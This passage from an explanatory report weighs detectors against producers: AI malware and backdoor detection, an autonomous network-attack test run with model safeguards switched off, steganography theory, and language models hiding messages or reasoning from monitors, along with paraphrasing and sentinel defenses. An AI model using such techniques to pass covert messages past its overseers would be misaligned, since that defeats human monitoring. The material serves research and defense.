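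The tests differ in other ways too. All the hard files were newer than the language models' training data, whereas that data may have included descriptions of the known drivers. Drivers are also only one kind of program. Microsoft's results can't separate these causes, but they show that a good score on known malware is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the files for which people most need help.

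The answer key is also open to doubt. Microsoft notes that malware classification "lacks a computable validator", so the final authority is an expert's judgment. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that in several cases the agent had contradicted a human expert and been right. The agent was also the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a strong enough case to justify automatically blocking a sample from an advanced hacking group.

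Microsoft's *Project Ire* web page repeats the driver results and gives no newer figures. As of August 2026, it still said the agent "will ship" as part of Defender, Microsoft's security software.

### Trident and changing malware

Malware authors constantly revise old programs and write new ones, so a detector trained on last year's files may miss more and more of this year's malware. This problem is called *concept drift*. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector regularly on new files labeled by experts, which is expensive.

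Saul and colleagues tried to make a detector that needs less of this. They used 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign Windows programs, most of which first appeared between September 2019 and September 2020, along with sandbox reports of what each program did. They trained the detectors on the first month's files and tested them on files from the following twelve months.

The simplest approach was to have a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read each report and decide whether the program was malware. On a sample of 1,000 files, it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. In one case, it flagged a harmless program partly because the program had changed the computer's internet proxy settings, a suspicious-looking change that 158 of the 7,006 benign programs from the first month also made.

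The researchers therefore had the language model turn the signs of malware it identified into rules that a computer could test. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs, and 8,648 of them passed a set of tests. The most important test was that a rule must not flag any benign program from the first month. Many of the remaining rules described the same behavior, so the researchers grouped them. A program that matches no rule is treated as benign, one that matches more than six groups is treated as malware, and the language model decides the cases in between.

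Trident takes a majority vote of three checkers: these rules, the language model's own reading of the report, and a decision tree (an older kind of classifier) that uses only the file's structure. A special procedure settles ties.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with the language model for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Decision tree | 93.6% | 0.10% |
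| Decision tree, retrained every month | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Recall differs little, but the false-alarm rates matter a great deal when malware is rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, about 76% of the files Trident flagged would be malware, compared with about 1% of those flagged by the language model alone.

The averages hide the effect of time. The study gives separate miss rates for families of malware that were in the training data and for new families. Weighting them by how common each kind was gives the overall recall in the first and last months of the test:

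| Detector | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, never retrained | 95% | 83% |
| Rules, with the language model for unclear cases | 94% | 95% |

Saul and colleagues attribute the difference to what each detector examines. A malware author who updates a program changes its structure, sometimes without meaning to, but finding a new way to do the same harm is much harder. One program in the test belonged to a family that first appeared four months after training. The decision tree missed it, but the rules caught it because it behaved like three older families.

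Most of the malware that the behavior rules missed had very short sandbox reports, because the program had crashed or done little during the run. The decision tree doesn't depend on those reports, so combining it with the rules worked best.

Gemini 3 Pro is years newer than the malware in this test and may have learned about some of it in training. To check, the researchers collected nearly 5,000 malicious programs that first appeared in 2026, after the model's training data ended. New rules from a closely related model caught 93.9% of the 589 programs held back for testing, almost the same as before, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. The researchers couldn't collect new benign programs, so they didn't measure false alarms on current software. They also didn't track how well the new rules worked from month to month.

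### Testing in advance and choosing the moment

The malware in these tests had changed for reasons unrelated to Trident, including its writers' efforts to evade the detectors of the time. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research which found that malware writers often submit early versions to public detection services and revise them before release. A detector's recall on malware revised this way may be far lower on release day than its average on older files.

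Defenders can limit this by keeping some detectors private. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) expect that attackers will adapt their programs to the public AI models and that defenders will therefore need their own models, which outsiders can't query.

After malware is released, the defender has the last move, as with the stored Olympic samples. Microsoft's Defender runs on more than a billion devices, so analyzing one victim's file can protect all the others. But if a new program reaches 1,000 computers a day and analysts identify it on the third day, about 3,000 computers will have encountered it unprotected. A test on stored files doesn't count that exposure, only the eventual recall, which may be perfect.

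An attacker can also wait for a time, such as a holiday weekend, when even a short delay is enough. None of the detector studies measures how much damage malware does before anyone recognizes it.

### Malicious packages and hidden backdoors

Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made code downloaded from public collections. An attacker who publishes a malicious package, or corrupts a popular one, can reach everyone who installs it. Checkers have an advantage here because they can usually read the source code.

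False alarms have been the main difficulty. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors for PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, flag 15% to 30% of legitimate packages. The paper's own detector, PyGuard, learned from those tools' mistakes and combines exact pattern matching with a language model's reading of the context. In the paper's test, PyGuard raised 2 false alarms, compared with 1,927 to 2,117 for the existing tools, and 99.5% of its verdicts were right. Its accuracy was 98.3% on deliberately hard-to-read code and 98.1% on packages from npm, the main collection for JavaScript.

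PyGuard also found 219 malicious packages that nobody had reported before, but this count doesn't reveal its recall, because nobody knows how many it missed. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a detector for several programming languages that examines a package's own code and can miss harm that comes from other packages the package depends on. Stricter instructions to the language model might catch more of these cases but would probably cause more false alarms.

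Checking is harder when only the compiled program is available. Grabowski and colleagues, most of them at the software company Quesma, modified open-source server programs to include *backdoors*, hidden ways for an attacker to take control. They compiled the programs and removed the names that help people navigate the code. AI agents with reverse-engineering tools then had to find each backdoor and, in most tasks, give its location.

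Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026, found these backdoors 49% of the time, although a skilled person could have found them fairly easily. In one program, it located the right function and identified that the function executed system commands, but treated this as part of the program's normal work without checking where the commands came from. Models also reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro described a backdoor in the handling of a setting that the source code only reads as a number.

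Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* shows how quickly the best scores rose on this fixed set of programs:

| Model | Released | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning setting | December 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |

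Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% and had a false-alarm rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and even if 30 of them were harmless programs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use would require a rate below 0.001%. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor and a detector found half of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about 83% of its flags would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 17%, about one flag in 3,500 would be correct.

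Newer models may also reduce the advantage producers gain by making their programs hard to analyze. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026), a reverse-engineering benchmark, compared ordinary programs with protected versions. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as well on the protected versions, at 1.5 times the cost per point, while the cost for weaker models rose by a factor of up to 35. This suggests that protection delays checkers less as they improve, though the benchmark measures how well models understand programs, not whether they can tell malicious ones from harmless ones. Even on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved only 31.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 only 26.9%.

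### Network attacks with nobody watching

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results that seem to show attackers gaining a large lead over defenders. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, always failed (for the overall result, see AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

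The results are strong evidence that attackers' tools are improving fast, but they don't measure the balance between producers and checkers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated controls but no security team monitoring it or responding. Nobody had to decide whether a particular file or action was malicious, so the test gives no recall or false-alarm rate. In a 15-hour run, a human team or an AI model of the same generation would have had a long time to notice something.

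The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Both conditions affect how far the results apply to public use of the models. Even with both corrected, the test would lack a checker. Researchers could add one by repeating the attacks against detectors built on equally capable models and recording how many attacks the detectors stop in time and how often they interrupt ordinary work.

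Those interruptions are one reason defenders may be slower to use the same technology. A detector that blocks a hospital's own software causes harm, whereas an attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails. In September, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that automated defenses would struggle to keep pace (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By then, software makers were repairing security flaws at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In November, the center's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Experts still hadn't seen flaws being exploited more often (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), though such counts include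 only the attacks that somebody has noticed.

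## Steganography

On July 5, 2018, an employee of General Electric emailed a picture of a sunset from work to a private address. According to *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), the picture concealed 40 Excel and MATLAB files, but it looked ordinary and the company's intrusion detection system did not flag it. This is *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. Encryption hides only the content of a message, so an onlooker can still see that someone has sent one.

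The checker has to decide whether an artifact carries a hidden message. It can't find the message by running the artifact, as it might find a hidden flaw in code, because the message changes nothing for an ordinary reader. Pessimists therefore expect checkers to do worst in this domain. Steganography also has a mathematical theory of detection, which lets researchers ask whether the producer has an advantage that no improvement in checkers could remove.

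### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows the prisoners' method and lacks only their shared secret key.

A *passive warden* only reads the letters, while an *active warden* may also rewrite them before delivery. Rewriting can destroy a hidden message even if it goes undetected. The main limits on detection apply to passive wardens.

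### Cachin's bound

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's task as a choice between two explanations for a letter. Either it came from the distribution of ordinary letters, or it came from the distribution of letters that carry hidden messages. The closer the two distributions are, the less the warden can learn from reading. Cachin measures the difference by the *relative entropy*,

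*D* = sum over all letters *x* of *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of *x* among ordinary letters and *Q*(*x*) its probability among letters with hidden messages. The unit is bits, and *D* is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Suppose that half of ordinary letters mention the weather, that 68% of letters with hidden messages do, and that nothing else differs. Then *D* is about 0.1 bits. A warden who accuses the writer of every letter that mentions the weather catches 68% of the hidden messages, but also accuses half the innocent writers.

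For any detector with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, Cachin's bound is

*f* log₂(*f*/*r*) + (1 − *f*) log₂((1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*)) ≤ *D*.

If the detector never accuses an innocent writer, *f* is zero and the bound becomes

share of hidden messages missed ≥ 2^(−*D*).

At 0.1 bits, a detector that raises no false alarms misses at least 93% of hidden messages, since 2^(−0.1) is 0.933. Allowing a 1% false-alarm rate helps little, because the detector still can't catch more than about 10% of them. If one letter in 100 carried a hidden message, at most about 9% of the letters this detector flagged would contain one.

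This limit is more damaging to the checker than Cohen's proof about viruses, because Cachin's bound applies to the average letter the warden receives, whereas Cohen's proof may concern only programs that never occur in practice. The bound also holds however much computing power the warden has, so a more capable model can approach the limit but can't pass it.

If *D* is zero, the scheme is *perfectly secure*, and the warden learns nothing from a letter about whether it carries a message. Such schemes exist when the sender knows the distribution of ordinary text exactly. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues characterized the perfectly secure schemes in 2023 and identified those that carry the most information. The warden would gain nothing by storing letters to test with better detectors later, as the Olympic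 authorities do with athletes' samples.

It is less clear how often senders can meet the condition. Cachin warns that the theory is only as good as its description of real messages. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that anyone is unlikely ever to build a perfectly secure scheme for photographs, because neither the sender nor the warden knows their exact distribution. A language model, however, computes a probability for every possible next word. If the warden expects to see the model's output, a sender with access to those probabilities knows the distribution exactly.

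### The square-root law

Most real schemes are imperfect, and the warden can exploit this by collecting more letters. The relative entropies of independent letters add up, so ten letters at 0.1 bits each make one bit. For a warden who never accuses wrongly, the minimum miss rate falls from 93% with one letter to 50% with ten and about 0.1% with 100. Cachin shows that if the warden accepts some fixed rate of false alarms, the best detector's misses eventually fall at about this pace.

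The prisoners can respond by hiding less in each letter. In the weather example, suppose they halve the difference from the usual 50%, so that 59% of their letters mention the weather instead of 68%. The relative entropy falls to 0.024 bits per letter, about a quarter of its former value, so four of these letters give the warden roughly as much evidence as one of the earlier ones. If the amount hidden in a letter is proportional to the difference, the four letters together carry only twice as much hidden information as one earlier letter.

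The general result, known as the *square-root law*, is that at a constant risk of detection, the amount a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the amount of text or the size of the picture. A text a hundred times as long can hide only ten times as much, so the hidden share falls to a tenth. A sender who keeps the hidden share constant will almost certainly give the warden enough evidence to detect the hiding eventually, as *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains for a series of images.

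Researchers conjectured the law in 2006 and tested it on photographs in 2008. The 2009 paper on Markov covers proved it under simplifying assumptions, including that the sender's changes to the picture are independent of one another. By 2019, both hiding and detection had improved considerably, so Vlasov repeated the 2008 experiments with the best methods then available. The law still held on two large sets of images, though with the newer hiding methods capacity grew slightly faster than the square root, closer to √*N* × log *N* for a picture of *N* pixels.

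Vlasov's experiment comes close to testing what happens when producers and checkers both improve. However, the square root law describes only how capacity grows with size. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) notes that the law doesn't give the constant that multiplies the square root. A new detector could cut the amount that can be hidden safely in every picture to a tenth, and the law would still hold. Researchers would have to compare the constants across generations of producers and checkers to see which side was gaining.

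The square root law does not apply to perfectly secure schemes. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin prove that, under their assumptions, the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the text or picture that carries it without increasing the risk of detection.

### Recognizing AI-written text

Similar mathematics applies to distinguishing AI-written text from human writing, where the producer hides who wrote the text instead of a message inside it.

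*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference between the two kinds of writing by their *total variation distance*, *t*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the weather example, it is 0.18, the difference between 68% and 50%.

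Sadasivan and colleagues then consider a detector that has to say which of two texts is the AI's, when one is human and one is AI-written. They prove that the share of such pairs it ranks correctly is at most

1/2 + *t* − *t*²/2.

When the distance *t* is 0.5, the best possible detector ranks 87.5% of pairs correctly. When *t* is 0.1, it ranks 59.5% correctly, not much better than a coin toss. Recall can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than *t*, so when *t* is 0.1, a school that tolerated false accusations against 1% of honest students could catch at most 11% of AI-written essays.

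Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this result is too pessimistic because it assumes the checker has only one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. Unless the distributions are identical, enough samples will separate them. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/*t*², so if *t* falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the checker needs about four times as many. The square-root law follows from the same relationship between small differences and large samples.

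The two results are compatible, and which one matters more depends on how much text the checker has. The reply's result can help a platform with thousands of posts from one account, but not a teacher with one short essay. The calculation also assumes that every sample comes from the same source, so an account that mixes human and AI posts would be harder to classify.

Detection gets harder over time if *t*, the gap between model and human text, shrinks. Sadasivan and colleagues give some evidence that more advanced models write more like humans. But developers mostly train models to be useful rather than to write like a typical person, and a capable model may keep a recognizable style.

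Actual detectors may also fall well short of the best possible one. Chakraborty and colleagues tested theirs on models no newer than Llama 2, so their experiments support the mathematics more than they show how well detectors work on current text. Loth and colleagues note that detectors have done worse on newer generations of models.

### How well language models hide messages

A theoretically secure scheme is dangerous only if someone can carry it out. Across published tests, language models could hide a little information on their own, and newer models were generally better at it.

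*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 28 models could hide a sequence of digits in their answer to an ordinary question. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, though it fell sharply for every model as the sequences got longer. Some newer GPT models did worse than older ones because they refused more often. When models also had to solve a mathematics problem in secret, none of 83 attempts produced correct hidden reasoning. A later version of *NEST*, with 34 models, also concluded that models struggle to reason and hide at the same time. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, so the best models can probably hide more now.

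*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* tested whether models could hide messages from a monitor. Under ordinary conditions they couldn't hide even short ones, but they could when the researchers gave them extra help.

These studies may miss some of what models can do. Researchers commonly count a message as hidden only if a second model recovers it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, used a program to search 7,200 responses directly and found 168 hidden messages that the receiving model had failed to read. A correct answer from the receiver also doesn't prove that it read the message from the text. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 cases, the receiver still reported the original in 44 of them.

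Monitors also improve, and if a scheme is imperfect, a more capable monitor may notice differences that an older one missed. The monitor's capability stops mattering only when the hiding is close to perfect.

### Rewriting as a defense

An active warden can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Many hidden messages depend on details that an ordinary reader doesn't need, so paraphrasing a letter can destroy the hidden message while keeping the letter's meaning. Cachin's bound doesn't protect the sender against this, because it only limits detection.

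Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that hidden messages are fragile when the prisoners have no secret key, for example because they are still trying to agree on one. The number of changes the warden must make to break their channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. Surprisingly, this means that spreading a message over more text makes it less robust.

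In an early test on language models, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) found that paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Three bits can distinguish eight prearranged meanings. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte report could carry 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters at 8 bits each.

A defense that rewrites only suspicious text still depends on its detector. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested such a defense on 104 innocent responses and on versions of them that carried hidden messages. Some messages were dozens or hundreds of bits long, and others were only one to four bits. A message counted as stopped if the receiver couldn't recover it in full.

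| What the defense rewrites | Long messages stopped | Short messages stopped | Innocent responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Whatever a sensitive detector flags | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Whatever a cautious detector flags | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The same rewriting program stopped nearly all the short messages or nearly none, depending on how often the detector triggered it. In theory, short messages disturb a text less and so are harder to detect. But the short and longer messages also used different hiding methods, so length may not be the whole explanation. Dimgba and Williams included a third kind of message that a fixed rule could recognize, and the defense removed it every time.

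The rewriting model had about 2 billion parameters, while the models that wrote the responses had about 7 billion. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 rewrote answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. A weaker checker can therefore disrupt a stronger producer's hidden messages without understanding them. This is rare among domains where the producer is trying to deceive.

However, Dimgba and Williams tested messages hidden by fixed programs, and a model trained to get messages past a rewriter is harder to stop. They cite a 2025 study by Mathew and colleagues, in which neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently stopped trained models from communicating secretly. In their own follow-up, some senders could react to failure. By the last round, those senders delivered 12 of 48 messages, compared with 6 for senders that couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for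 multiple comparisons.

Rewriting every response also has a drawback, which mostly affects innocent users. Even the defense that used the sensitive detector rewrote about a third of innocent responses. If one response out of every 1,000 carried a hidden message, this defense would alter more than 300 innocent responses to stop at most one message.

The changes harm some texts more than others. In the 2023 test, paraphrasing barely affected answers to mathematics questions but reduced scores on a test of general instructions by 8%. Dimgba and Williams found that rewritten innocent responses had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96 on an automated measure of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. They caution that such a score can't confirm that every fact, instruction or line of code survived. Changing one digit in a drug dose, for example, would hardly affect the score.

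### Watching the receiver

Rewriting preserves the meaning of a text, so a signal in the meaning may survive. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that pairs of models could develop private meanings for ordinary messages when their only feedback was whether the receiver had understood.

A checker can instead look for the effects of a hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this approach suits the written reasoning of AI models, because nobody has a reliable sample of innocent reasoning to compare it with. Identifying such a sample would already require a way to detect hidden messages, which the checker lacks.

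Their method gives the same text to two models. One is the suspected receiver. The other, the *sentinel*, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The researchers measure how much the text improves each model's performance on a task, and define

steganographic gap = receiver's improvement − sentinel's improvement.

Suppose both models solve 50% of a set of problems without the text. With it, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 55%. The improvements are 40 and 5 points, so the gap is 35. Most of the text's usefulness is available only to the receiver, which suggests the text contains something the sentinel can't read.

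The receiver's behavior can expose even a perfectly secure message, because Cachin's bound limits only what a warden can learn from the letters themselves. A warden who found nothing suspicious in two prisoners' letters would still notice if both prisoners arrived at the same gate at the same hour.

A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver may benefit less from an innocent text, which would cause a false alarm. The checker must also choose a task on which the hidden information is useful. For example, a hidden message about an escape plan won't improve the receiver's score on a mathematics test. If the receiver waits to act on the message, the checker has nothing to measure until it acts.
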